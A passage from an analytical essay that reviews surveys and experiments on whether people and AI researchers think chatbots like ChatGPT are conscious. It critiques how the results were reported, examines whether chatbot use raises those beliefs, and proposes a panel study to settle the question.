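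Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the surveys, then, but a change in public opinion is only one of the other possible explanations. Unlike the 2023 respondents, the 2024 respondents also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and after each answer they saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was wrong more than a third of the time. Seeing ChatGPT apparently make mistakes, such as mixing up which of Colombia and Germany has more people, might make respondents think less of it in general.

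Colombatto and colleagues could check this because they had randomised the task order. The 209 people who did the advice task first gave a mean consciousness rating of 24.2, while the 201 who gave their ratings first had a mean of 18.7. So the advice task did not lower the ratings and may have raised them. The people who rated first are also the fairest comparison with 2023, and their mean was about 7 points below the 2023 mean, compared with 4 points for the whole sample.

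The order effect is doubtful. It was just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the Bayes factor of 0.76 means the data were slightly more likely if order made no difference. The check also compared average ratings, whereas comparing how many people in each group answered 1 would have tested more directly whether the task explains the drop from 67% to 57%.

The advice task may also have affected the results by changing who stayed in the sample. On about one question in ten, respondents had to report which country ChatGPT had just chosen, and the researchers excluded 82 people who got fewer than 70% of these checks right. The 2023 survey had no advice task, so it cannot have used this filter, although it may have used others. Careless respondents can greatly affect a count of floor answers, because someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale will almost never hit 1.

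If the 82 excluded people had stayed in and rated ChatGPT's consciousness at random, about 36% of people would have given the lowest rating, instead of 43%, and the mean would have been about 26. Those figures are close to the 33% and 25.6 from 2023. This is an extreme case, since a person can lose track of which country ChatGPT picked and still give a considered opinion about consciousness. But stricter screening could produce much of the drop without anyone changing their mind.

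Colombatto and colleagues also suspect that the samples differed. They doubt that growing familiarity with chatbots lowered the ratings, because people who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings in 2023. The two surveys had different participants, tasks and exclusions, so comparing them is not enough to tell whether the public became more sceptical.

### From "some possibility" to "yes"

The change in wording starts in the first paper. In the abstract, Colombatto and Fleming write that a majority attributed "some possibility" of phenomenal consciousness to language models. In the concluding paragraph, they write that a third of the sample thought ChatGPT "definitely did not" have subjective experience and two-thirds thought it had "varying degrees" of it.

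In that sentence, the bottom of the scale expresses certainty, while the other points express an amount of consciousness. But if a 1 means "definitely not", a person who answers 5 may only not have ruled consciousness out.

McKenzie quotes Colombatto, who interprets the whole scale as an amount, with some respondents attributing "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT and others thinking it is as conscious as a human. On that reading, everyone who answered above 1 is saying that ChatGPT is conscious, even if only very faintly. Reporting the survey this way would be fair only if all the respondents had used the scale as Farid did in the previous section.

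The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, publicised the paper in July 2024 with a press release headlined "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes". Nobody in the survey had answered a yes-or-no question, and fewer than half can have answered above the midpoint. According to the subheading, most people also think models like ChatGPT "can experience feelings and memories", but respondents rated memory near the top of the 65 mental states and most of the emotions near the bottom. The release also quotes Colombatto saying that for most of the general public AI consciousness is "already a reality".

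News coverage went a little further. Live Science opened its article by saying that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", though lower down it reported that 67% had attributed the *possibility* of consciousness. Its headline was about "most ChatGPT users", but 43% of the sample had never used ChatGPT. Futurism, in *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality*, likewise referred to misconceptions among ChatGPT's "most active users", and said that two-thirds of those surveyed "seem to erroneously believe that ChatGPT is conscious". That two-thirds would include anyone who answered 10 because they thought there was a 10% chance.

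Researchers have made similar slips, even though they usually cite the paper and not the press release. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) writes that in recent surveys the majority of participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious". Peters cites two surveys, Colombatto and Fleming's and a South Korean one by Kang and colleagues, but participants in the South Korean survey rated Claude 3 Opus, not ChatGPT. Peters makes this slip in a paper that aims to distinguish the many attitudes people can express by saying "ChatGPT is conscious".

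Other papers report the majority but omit the low ratings. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* states that chatbots "tend to elicit high attributions of consciousness", and supports this with a finding, apparently Colombatto and Fleming's, that most US participants attributed at least some form of it. But the share of people who answered above the lowest rating can't show that attributions are high, because it would be 100% even if everyone answered 2. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) refers more cautiously to "many users", but says they attribute "some degree" of consciousness, where the abstract had "some possibility". Even Colombatto and colleagues, summarising the 2023 result at the start of their second paper, write of "some possibility of human-like consciousness". The scale they describe mentions only conscious experiences, and a respondent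 could think there was some chance ChatGPT had those without thinking they would be anything like a human's.

Caviola read the same survey as evidence of public scepticism. He reports the two-thirds figure together with the median of 16, which gives readers a much better idea of the answers, and concludes that people attribute too little sentience to ChatGPT for it to carry real moral weight. This conclusion also depends on treating the ratings as amounts. Caviola describes the ends of the scale as "not at all" and "very much", but those labels were for the mental-state ratings, not the consciousness question. If people meant 16 as a probability, they were giving about a one-in-six chance of full consciousness, which is far above the 1-in-1,000 threshold that Sebo and Long propose for taking precautions and would be strange to call negligible. Caviola also writes of sentience, though the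 question was about conscious experience.

### What a survey report should give

A report of these ratings should start with the exact question and the labels at both ends of the scale, so readers know whether a rating means how likely consciousness is or how much of it there is. It should then give the share of people who chose the lowest point, because that answer has the clearest meaning, followed by the shares below, exactly at and above the midpoint. The median is more informative than the mean when so many answers are at one end. The report should also include the quartiles, because two samples with the same median can be spread very differently. A histogram shows the whole distribution, and researchers who have one should publish it next to the headline figure.

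In the 2024 survey, 43% of respondents chose the lowest possible rating, half answered 6 or less, and no more than about 35% can have answered above the midpoint. A journalist could fairly summarize the survey with that sentence instead of "most people say yes".

In the South Korean survey, Kang and colleagues also counted everyone above the lowest point, which gave them a majority of 91%. If the responses are divided at the midpoint instead, 46% of people leaned towards thinking that the model was conscious, 24% leaned against and 30% were in the middle. These respondents were much more willing than the Americans to consider a chatbot conscious, but they had just rated 99 passages of a chatbot's writing. They also weren't representative of the public, since 115 of them had a university degree and only seven were 50 or older.

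## Estimates from the wider public and from AI researchers

The surveys about ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus each covered one model. Other researchers have asked about AI systems in general, and some have asked people who work on AI the same questions.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025, most of them in Europe. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the claim that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness, though some in both groups agreed with it. About a fifth of the practitioners expected AI models to need legal protections resembling human rights at some point.

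This suggests that scepticism is not limited to Americans, but the evidence is weak. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Their question also asked about thought and consciousness together, so someone who believes that AI models think but feel nothing could not answer accurately. Agreement on a five-point scale also does not show how likely people think it is that AI models are conscious.

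### The chance now, in 2034 and in 2100

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents for percent chances, and 368 US adults and 265 AI researchers gave usable answers. Both halves answered the question about "never". In the table, the range after each median covers the middle half of the answers.

| An AI system with subjective experience… | Public, median | Public, mean | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, mean |
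|---|---|---|---|---|
| exists in 2024 | 5% (0–25%) | 16% | 1% (0–10%) | 12% |
| will exist in 2034 | 30% (7–60%) | 36% | 25% (5–60%) | 34% |
| will exist in 2100 | 60% (24–95%) | 58% | 70% (30–95%) | 61% |
| will never exist | 25% (3–70%) | 37% | 10% (1–50%) | 29% |

The typical AI researcher thought the chance for 2024 was tiny, but a minority of people in each group gave high numbers, so the means are far above the medians. At least a quarter of each group answered 0%. The upper half of the answers averaged about 31% among the public and about 25% among the researchers.

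The public's and AI researchers' estimates for 2024 are closer than their medians of 5% and 1% suggest. Dreksler and colleagues compared the means, correcting for multiple comparisons, and found no statistically significant difference. They did find that the public gave a significantly higher probability that conscious AI will never arrive, even though the public's estimates for 2024 were, if anything, slightly higher.

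One possible reason is that laypeople tie experience more closely to ability. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks on a list an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. For working as a therapist, 68% of the public said it would, compared with 43% of the researchers. For chatting online without the other person realising they were talking to an AI, the figures were 31% and 21%. Someone who thinks good therapy takes real feeling might conclude that a chatbot has feelings because it comforts people well, which would raise estimates for the present, or that no machine will ever be a good therapist, which would raise estimates for "never".

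Both groups also overestimated the probabilities that other people gave. For 2034, the median answer was 30% among the public and 25% among AI researchers. When researchers guessed the typical answer, their median guess was 50% for both groups. The public's median guess was 40% for the public and 50% for AI researchers.

Respondents' median confidence in their forecasts was 52% among the public and 51% among the researchers. In both groups, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to about 75%.

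### How far to trust the researchers' figures

The AI researchers had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received invitations, 582 (6.2%) took part. Because the response rate was so low, the sample could differ considerably from the field.

The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so an interest in machine consciousness should not have made anyone more likely to accept. Respondents may still have differed from those who declined in other ways. The survey took about half an hour and paid the equivalent of $50, which probably appealed more to students than to senior staff, and 42% of those who gave an academic position were PhD students. Only about 18% of the sample worked in industry, so the results are a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the largest models.

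The estimates for the present also depend on how the question is asked, even when every version involves probabilities. Half of the respondents gave probabilities, and the other half named the year in which the chance would reach 10%. Among both the public and the researchers, at least three-quarters of those asked for a year named 2027 or later, which implies that they thought the chance in 2024 was below 10%. Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to everyone's answers, which let them compare the two halves directly. For 2025, the public's average probability was 22% among people who had given probabilities and 5% among people who had given years. For the researchers, it was 18% and 4%.

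People were assigned to the two forms at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference of opinion and may come from the wording. Respondents who had to name a year read that an AI system "will exist", so entering the current year or an earlier one may have seemed strange. But people who think the chance is negligible may also be more likely to enter 5 or 10 when given a box labelled 0 to 100. Either effect could make the public's median of 5% too high or too low, though the answers to both forms suggest that most people think conscious AI is unlikely to exist already.

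### The share who say yes

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents when AI systems would have each of eight faculties. For subjective experience, 18% of the public and 17% of the researchers chose 2024, meaning they thought it more likely than not that such a system already existed. This item comes close to a yes-or-no question about current systems, which the survey did not include.

The same survey found both that one in six AI researchers believes conscious AI already exists and that the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 1%. If 17% of the researchers who gave percentages also put the chance above 50%, their answers alone would account for at least two-thirds of the group's mean of 12%.

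The share falls sharply when the question is about pleasure or suffering. Only 6% of the public and 11% of the researchers thought that an AI system could probably already have positive or negative experiences, and 5% of the public and 6% of the researchers thought the same about emotions. In separate questions for researchers only, the median estimate of the chance that an AI system able to suffer existed in 2024 was 0%. For 2100 it was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience in general.

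Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, let respondents say they were not sure. For their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, they recruit US adults from commercial panels and weight the answers to match the population. In spring 2023 they defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences and asked 1,169 people whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient. The results were 19% yes, 42% no and 39% not sure.

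Of all respondents, 19% said yes and twice as many were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises the share who said yes to 31%, so the headline figure depends on whether an analyst counts them.

The 19% is almost the same as the 18% that Dreksler and colleagues found for subjective experience, but the match may be partly coincidence. The AIMS definition of sentience is closer to the Dreksler item on positive and negative experiences, for which the figure was 6%. The polling company Public First reported a similarly low figure of 5% in 2023. Estimates of how many people think AI already has an inner life differed about fourfold within a year or so, and a pollster could change the result substantially by choosing which inner states to mention.

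Anthis and colleagues had asked the same question in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answers had not changed significantly by spring 2023. But ratings of particular faculties did rise. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"), the average rating for AI's capacity to think analytically went from 63 to 67, and the average for its capacity to have feelings went from 34 to 37.

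In a further survey of 1,099 people in mid-2023, Anthis and colleagues asked about language models specifically. The average ratings were 58 for thinking analytically, 48 for being rational, 41 for self-awareness, 33 for experiencing emotions and 32 for having feelings. People rated reasoning above feeling, as they did for ChatGPT. But the ratings for emotions and feelings were nearly three times the average of 12 that Colombatto and colleagues found for experience a year later, on a scale with the same labels.

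ChatGPT may seem less emotional to people than "large language models", a phrase many respondents probably first saw in the survey. The samples also differed. Colombatto and colleagues removed 82 people who had not followed their advice task closely, while Anthis and colleagues removed those who failed an attention check. These exclusions can matter because, when most careful answers are near the bottom of a scale, a modest number of people who leave the slider near the middle can raise the average a lot.

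### Credences from specialists and from a model

Most people have probably thought little about the question. Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people who had thought about it more, including researchers who study AI consciousness, philosophers of mind, AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Caviola said in the PRISM podcast episode *A Future with Digital Minds?* that the survey took over an hour and asked people to give reasons for their estimates.

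The questions were about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that have subjective experience and at least as much capacity for welfare as a typical human. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. Most experts were confident that none would appear in 2025. The median estimate was a 50% chance that the first would appear by 2050 and a 65% chance by the end of the century.

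Someone whose credences matched the first two medians would give a 27% chance that digital minds will never exist. Of this, 10 percentage points come from the possibility that they cannot exist, and 17 from the possibility that they could exist but nobody builds one. Dreksler and colleagues' question about "never" combined both kinds of doubt in a single number.

Caviola warned that people may choose to study digital minds because they already think them likely, which would inflate the estimates. Studying the arguments might instead persuade them. Caviola took some reassurance from the similar answers given by the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, although those researchers were recruited through their publications. The researchers' medians were close, at a 50% chance by 2050 and 70% by 2100.

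But the AI researchers were asked about a lower bar, because any subjective experience counted, however faint. Caviola said in the PRISM interview that the experts' estimates would probably rise if the bar were lowered in this way. So if both groups had answered the same question, the experts would probably have given higher estimates than the AI researchers, which is what a selection effect would produce.

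Shiller and colleagues instead built the Digital Consciousness Model, published in January 2026. For each theory in the model, they start with a probability that a system is conscious and revise it using evidence about the system's features. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and it was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems.

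The final probability depends heavily on the starting one. To see why, suppose the combined evidence is twice as likely if a language model is not conscious as if it is. By Bayes' rule, this halves the odds:

| Starting probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% |

These illustrative numbers show that people can agree completely about the evidence and still end up on opposite sides of 50%, so the direction and size of the revision are more informative than the final figure. The same is true of survey answers, because a credence of 5% could come from someone who started at 10% and found the evidence discouraging, or from someone who started at 1% and was impressed by ChatGPT.

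### Do only 23% think it possible?

In the same interview, Caviola said that the experts' numbers would surprise ordinary people, because only about 23% of people who have never thought about AI consciousness think it is possible in principle.

The finding that only 23% think conscious AI is possible is hard to reconcile with the forecasts. At least half of the public respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave conscious AI a 75% chance or more of existing at some point, and at least three-quarters gave it 30% or more. Anything that will exist must be possible, so nobody can coherently give conscious AI a higher chance of existing than of being possible.

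The 23% and the experts' 90% differ partly because the first is a share of people and the second is a median probability. A fairer comparison is the chance that conscious AI will ever exist. The experts' median was 73%. The public's median for "never" was 25%, which leaves 75%. The experts had a more demanding definition, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives no sign that the public finds the idea absurd.

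The form of the question probably explains much of the remaining conflict. The AIMS respondents of spring 2023 answered several versions, so differences between samples cannot account for the following results:

- Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% said yes, 38% were not sure and 24% said no.
- Asked how many years it would take, only 10% said that it would never happen.
- Asked how likely it was within 100 years, they gave an average of 64%.

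At least 14% of the sample must have said that AI could never be sentient but then not answered "never" when asked for a date. Saying that conscious AI is possible in principle requires a claim about the nature of consciousness, while someone with no view on that can still give a probability such as 30%.

Even some AI researchers use the word "possibility" loosely. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of them whether there was a possibility that AI systems able to suffer could ever exist, and 67% said there was, while 33% said there was not. But at least 75% gave a chance of 10% or more that such systems would exist in 2100, so at least 20 researchers must have given both that answer and "no possibility". If specialists in a mathematical field do this, laypeople who say "not possible" may often mean "not likely".

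Definitions also affect the answers. In the item about eight faculties, 24% of the public said that AI would never have subjective experience, 47% said it would never have positive and negative experiences, and 52% said it would never have emotions. When Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents what consciousness requires, 61% of the public included emotions and only 51% included subjective experience. A question that leaves "consciousness" undefined could therefore draw as many denials as a question about emotions. Definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because AIMS defined sentience in terms of happiness and suffering, and only 24% of its respondents said that AI could never be sentient.

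Differences between samples could account for some of the gap between 23% and the 38% in AIMS. Caviola was describing people new to the subject, whereas Dreksler and colleagues' respondents had considered eight mental faculties and read a definition before making their forecasts. A little reflection may make people more open to the idea. The best test would be to give everyone in one sample the same definition, then randomly assign them either a yes-or-no question about possibility or a percent-chance question. If the form of the question caused the conflict, it would reappear between the two groups.

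### Is the public sceptical?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these findings. Colombatto and Fleming emphasised that most people attribute some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, and Anthis and colleagues called the extent to which people perceive minds in AI "surprisingly high". By contrast, Caviola argues that people attribute little sentience to current AI, and a 2025 paper by Ladak and Caviola is titled *Digital Sentience Skepticism*. Some of the same studies have been used to support both conclusions. For example, Dreksler and colleagues cite Colombatto and Fleming's survey among those showing that people are sceptical about current systems but do not rule out conscious AI in the future.

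The percent-chance answers support both descriptions of the present. At least half of the public gave a 2024 probability of 5% or more, and at least a quarter gave 0%. So between 50% and 75% granted some chance, which can be cited as evidence that most people grant the possibility. The ChatGPT surveys' figures for answers above the lowest point on the scale, 67% and 57%, both fall within that range.

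AI researchers gave a median credence of 1%, and at least 133 of the 265 put the chance at 1% or higher. The counting method behind the headline "most people say yes" would therefore also show that most AI researchers say yes. For current systems, "sceptical" describes the typical answer in both groups much better, although about a sixth of each group thought conscious AI probably existed already.

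The public's median estimate was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, so "sceptical" does not describe its expectations for the future well. The 23% figure is the main evidence for scepticism about machine consciousness as such, but it is also the least consistent with the others.

The forecasts also imply how opinion should change. Someone with coherent credences who gives a 30% chance that conscious AI will exist in 2034 should expect to give 30% on average when that year comes, though their actual figure may be higher or lower. The public's mean was 16% for 2024 and 36% for 2034. If people's expectations are right and opinion moves steadily between those dates, a survey with the same question should find a mean of about 21% at the end of 2026.

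## Whether using chatbots raises the estimates

Opinion might also change because more people are talking to chatbots. In Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey, people who reported using ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Colombatto described the link as causal in the University of Waterloo's press release, saying that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very unlike us has a mind. But the survey measured use and opinion only once, so it can't show which came first.

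The link may level off once people have tried ChatGPT, in which case daily users are no more inclined to see consciousness in it than people who used it once. If ratings instead climb steadily from rare to daily use, opinion could keep changing long after everybody has tried a chatbot. The press release gives only the direction of the link, but the data and code are public, so anyone can plot the average rating at each level of use.

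### Companions and tools

In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked respondents separately how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as Replika, which people use mainly for company. Respondents chose one of eight frequencies, which the researchers numbered from 0 ("never used") to 7 ("more than once a day"). The researchers then estimated how ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness varied with each kind of use, holding the other two constant.

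| Kind of AI | Median use | Difference in rating per step (95% interval) | Implied gap between the lowest and highest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | About once a week | 0.3 points (−1.0 to 1.6) | 2 points |
| Digital assistants | About once a day | 0.0 points (−1.3 to 1.2) | 0 points |
| Social AI | Never | 4.5 points (3.2 to 5.8) | 32 points |

Frequent users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots did not rate ChatGPT as noticeably more conscious, although the interval includes a gap of up to 11 points between the lowest and highest use. Frequent users of companion chatbots did rate it as noticeably more conscious. The link in the 2023 survey might therefore partly reflect companion use, since people who enjoy talking to Replika probably use ChatGPT too.

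The steps on this scale are unequal. Going from once a week to once a day is a sevenfold increase in use, but it counts as one step, the same as going from never to a couple of tries. So even a straight line on this scale means that estimates rise less with each additional conversation as use grows.

Careless answers may have inflated the estimate for social AI. Most people never used it, and half of the sample rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 or less, so someone who clicked at random would usually give higher answers than most people to both questions. If 10% of the sample had answered both questions at random, and the two answers were unrelated among everyone else, the estimate would still be about 1.1 points per step, a quarter of the actual estimate. Random clicking would produce almost no link with chatbot use, because average use was near the middle of the scale. The researchers had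 removed the least attentive respondents, so carelessness probably explains only part of the result.

Companions may matter more because of what they say about themselves. When Kang and colleagues had people rate passages written by Claude 3 Opus, the model tended to seem more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed its own emotions. It tended to seem less conscious in passages heavy on factual knowledge, and empathy towards the user made little difference. A companion asked about its day may write a good deal about its feelings, whereas someone who has a chatbot convert a recipe to metric units sees mostly knowledge.

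### Use and knowledge in South Korea

Kang and colleagues found that people who used ordinary chatbots more often tended to rate Claude 3 Opus as more likely to be conscious. Respondents reported their chatbot use on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (daily), and its correlation with the rated likelihood was 0.31. With only 123 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Only 16 of them had never used a chatbot, so the comparison is mostly between lighter and heavier users.

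The correlation with knowledge of language models was similar, at 0.34. Respondents scored from 0 to 18 on six items about how developers train language models, how the models work and how to use them. People who know more about language models presumably also use them more, so the two correlations may largely reflect the same thing. To separate knowledge from use, researchers would need to compare people who know the same amount but use chatbots more or less often, and people who use chatbots equally often but differ in knowledge.

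Kang and colleagues suggest that experience with language models may encourage belief in AI consciousness, and that public opinion may change as people become more familiar with the models. Their sample is a weak basis for predicting public opinion because it was small and almost all the participants were graduates under 50.

The order of the survey also gives some reason to doubt that using chatbots raises the estimates. Everyone read 99 passages of Claude's writing before giving an overall likelihood. If exposure quickly raised estimates, the passages should have brought non-users closer to daily users, but estimates were still correlated with use. This suggests that some of the difference existed before people started using chatbots, although daily users may also have had conversations unlike the passages.

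### Four people who answer 40

Four people who use a chatbot every day might each rate its consciousness at 40 on the 1–100 scale, while their neighbours who never use one answer 10.

Jonas would have answered 10 before he started using chatbots, but months of conversation with them changed his mind. Kira would have answered 40 all along. She has always half-believed that her car has moods, and she talks to a chatbot every day because it feels like company. Liam is 25 and loves new technology, so he tried chatbots early and read a lot of predictions about conscious machines. Mona thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot was conscious before she used it, and she still thinks so. But she has now compared many chatbots, and she gives the lowest ratings only to the clumsy ones.

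A third factor, such as age, can create a link between chatbot use and ratings even if neither affects the other. In a hypothetical sample, 100 people under 40 give an average rating of 30 and 100 older people give an average of 15, whether or not they use chatbots. If 80 of the younger people and 30 of the older ones are users, the average is about 26 among users and 18 among non-users, a gap of 8 points that comes entirely from age.

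The four explanations predict different results before people start using a chatbot, and after researchers randomly assign some non-users to use one:

| Explanation | Future users, before they start | 1–100 rating after assigned use | Percent chance after assigned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use changes people's minds (Jonas) | No higher than others | Rises | Rises |
| People inclined to see minds use chatbots more (Kira) | Already higher | Stays the same | Stays the same |
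| Age or enthusiasm drives both (Liam) | Already higher, but not among people of the same age and enthusiasm | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Familiarity changes how people use the scale (Mona) | No higher than others | Rises | Stays the same |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Kira's inclination may lead her to ask the chatbot how it feels, and its answers may then raise her credence further.

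### Reading a few of ChatGPT's answers

The best evidence for Jonas's explanation comes from experiments by the psychologists Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone. In an early one, described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated ChatGPT's experience and its agency, meaning its capacity to think, plan and act. They rated both higher after reading three short prompts with ChatGPT's answers.

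The three researchers published four experiments in 2026, covering ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. One of them summarises the results in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026). Ratings of agency rose after brief exposure, and ratings of experience also rose in some cases. Reading selected answers sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting with the model did. The researchers think this is because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the selected answers could show humour and creativity.

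This makes the experiments a doubtful guide to everyday use, which often consists of plain questions. The summary also doesn't give effect sizes, so it's unclear whether the ratings rose a little or a lot. People who rate a chatbot, read its best work and rate it again may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Some of the rise in agency ratings may also come from people learning what the chatbot can do. Someone who discovers that ChatGPT can plan a holiday has good reason to rate its planning higher without changing their mind about whether it feels anything.

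Another result from the same group gives some support to Mona's explanation. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people rated their own agency and experience higher after reading a language model's responses than before. The researchers concluded that exposure enhances people's perception of their own minds. But if people's ratings of themselves and of chatbots both rise, part of the reason may be that people rate more generously the second time.

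The 2024 ChatGPT survey included a randomised comparison that avoided repeated ratings. Colombatto and colleagues found weak evidence that seeing the supposed ChatGPT advice first raised the consciousness ratings, and even less effect on the other ratings. The average intelligence rating was 60 with the advice beforehand and 58 without it, and the average experience rating was 14 with it and 11 without. The advice was only the name of a country, so it gave people little reason to imagine a mind behind it.

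Descriptions of language models may influence people less than examples of the models' writing do. Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study with 529 people that varied whether a news story described the models in human or computational terms. The framing made no difference to the mental capacities people attributed to the models.

### Several weeks with a chatbot

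An experiment in which people read for a few minutes can't measure the effects of regular chatbot use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On days 7, 14 and 21, the chatbot group rated how much they agreed with statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself", and with statements about its feelings, agency and likeness to a human.

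This design can't show whether three weeks of use raised the ratings, because nobody rated Replika on day 1 and the control group rated the word games instead of Replika. It is more informative about Kira's explanation. The chatbot group used Replika on an average of 6.6 days a week, so the number of days can't explain much of the variation in their ratings. People who said on day 1 that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to later saw more humanlike qualities in Replika, with a correlation of 0.40.

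Guingrich and Graziano also tested which of 29 characteristics measured on day 1 best predicted the later ratings. The more conservative of their two statistical models kept six, which together explained about a third of the variation. Five of the six were participants' existing views about AI, including whether it is conscious.

Loneliness did not predict the ratings in this study, but in the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models. The strength of this link depended on how much they had used the models before. Loneliness could also lead people to use companion chatbots, which would make it a third factor, like Liam's enthusiasm.

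A follow-up survey to the Replika study shows how strongly chatbot users select themselves. Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika. If the people who attributed the most mind to Replika were the most likely to continue, a survey at that point would have found higher ratings among users than among people who had stopped, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

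*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to testing whether use changes belief. In randomised trials with 3,534 people, researchers adjusted language models' internal activity to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. After four weeks with relationship-seeking models, people's beliefs about AI consciousness in general had shifted, and they saw these models as relatively more like a friend than a tool. The abstract doesn't say which way the beliefs shifted, so the result can't be counted as a rise, but it does suggest that a chatbot's behaviour can affect what people believe about AI as a whole.

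Early reactions may also fade. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and came to like it less. In a later five-week study with more capable chatbots, people grew more attached. Neither result is about consciousness, but together they are a reason not to assume that a rise after three answers will continue for months.

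### Why average opinion has not simply risen

Surveys don't show average credence rising as more people use chatbots, as it should if using them raises people's credence. The share of people who rated ChatGPT above the lowest point on the scale fell from 67% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Anthis and colleagues also found no significant change between late 2021 and spring 2023 in the share of Americans who thought some AI was already sentient, although ChatGPT came out during that period.

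These results rule out a very large effect of use but are compatible with a moderate one. Suppose starting to use ChatGPT raises a person's rating by 10 points on average, and the share of users grew by 20 percentage points between the two ChatGPT surveys. The overall average would then rise by 10 × 0.2, or 2 points. That is about the standard error of the difference between the surveys, so a change in who took part could easily hide the rise.

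AI researchers' estimates are stronger evidence against the idea that every kind of familiarity raises credence. Researchers know the systems well, but their median credence that conscious AI already existed was 1%, compared with 5% among the public. One explanation is that use and technical knowledge have opposite effects. For example, if frequent use raised credence by 5 percentage points and a detailed understanding of language models lowered it by 10, a researcher with both would end up 5 points lower than a person with neither.

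In South Korea, though, people who knew more about language models gave higher ratings. The six items may have mostly identified keen users who had read about the technology, rather than people who build it. AI researchers also differ from the public in age, education and choice of career, any of which could affect their answers. A fairer test would be to ask AI researchers how often they use chatbots, and for what, then compare frequent users with similarly expert colleagues who rarely use them.

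### A panel study that could settle the direction

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find out whether chatbot use or higher estimates come first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that did this for loneliness, using surveys four months apart. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and people who increased their use tended to report more isolation afterwards. A single survey would have shown a correlation, but not that the influence seemed to run both ways.

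A panel on consciousness would ask the same people, every few months, for the percent chance that ChatGPT has any subjective experience. With their permission, it would also log how long they used each chatbot and what for, since people may misremember this. The analysis would estimate two equations:

credence now = *a* + *b* × (earlier credence) + *c* × (earlier use)

use now = *d* + *e* × (earlier use) + *f* × (earlier credence)

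A positive *c* would mean that people who use chatbots more tend to raise their credence afterwards, as Jonas did. A positive *f* would mean that people with a higher credence tend to use chatbots more later, as Kira's explanation predicts. The researchers should measure each person against their own usual level, because lasting differences between people, such as Liam's enthusiasm, could otherwise make both numbers positive.

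Even then, something that changes during the study could affect both use and credence. A man whose relationship ends might start talking to a companion chatbot and also become more willing to believe it is conscious. To deal with this, researchers could recruit people who rarely use chatbots and randomly assign them a free companion chatbot, a free work assistant, or an unrelated subscription. If the first two groups used their chatbots about equally often, comparing them would show whether the kind of use matters apart from the amount.

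Some people will ignore the gift, and some in the comparison group will start using a chatbot anyway. The usual correction is

effect of use = difference in average credence ÷ difference in the share who use a chatbot

If the gift raises the share of users from 30% to 50% and average credence by 1 point, the estimated effect of using a chatbot is 5 points (1 ÷ 0.2) among people who use one only because of the gift. This assumes that the gift affects credence only by getting people to use a chatbot.

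To test Mona's explanation, each survey should also include the 1–100 scale and ask people to rate a dog and a thermostat on it. If those ratings rise along with ChatGPT's, people have probably changed how they use the scale. Another group should answer the questions only at the end, because answering them repeatedly may make people think more about consciousness. Companies often update their chatbots, so the logs should record which model each person used.

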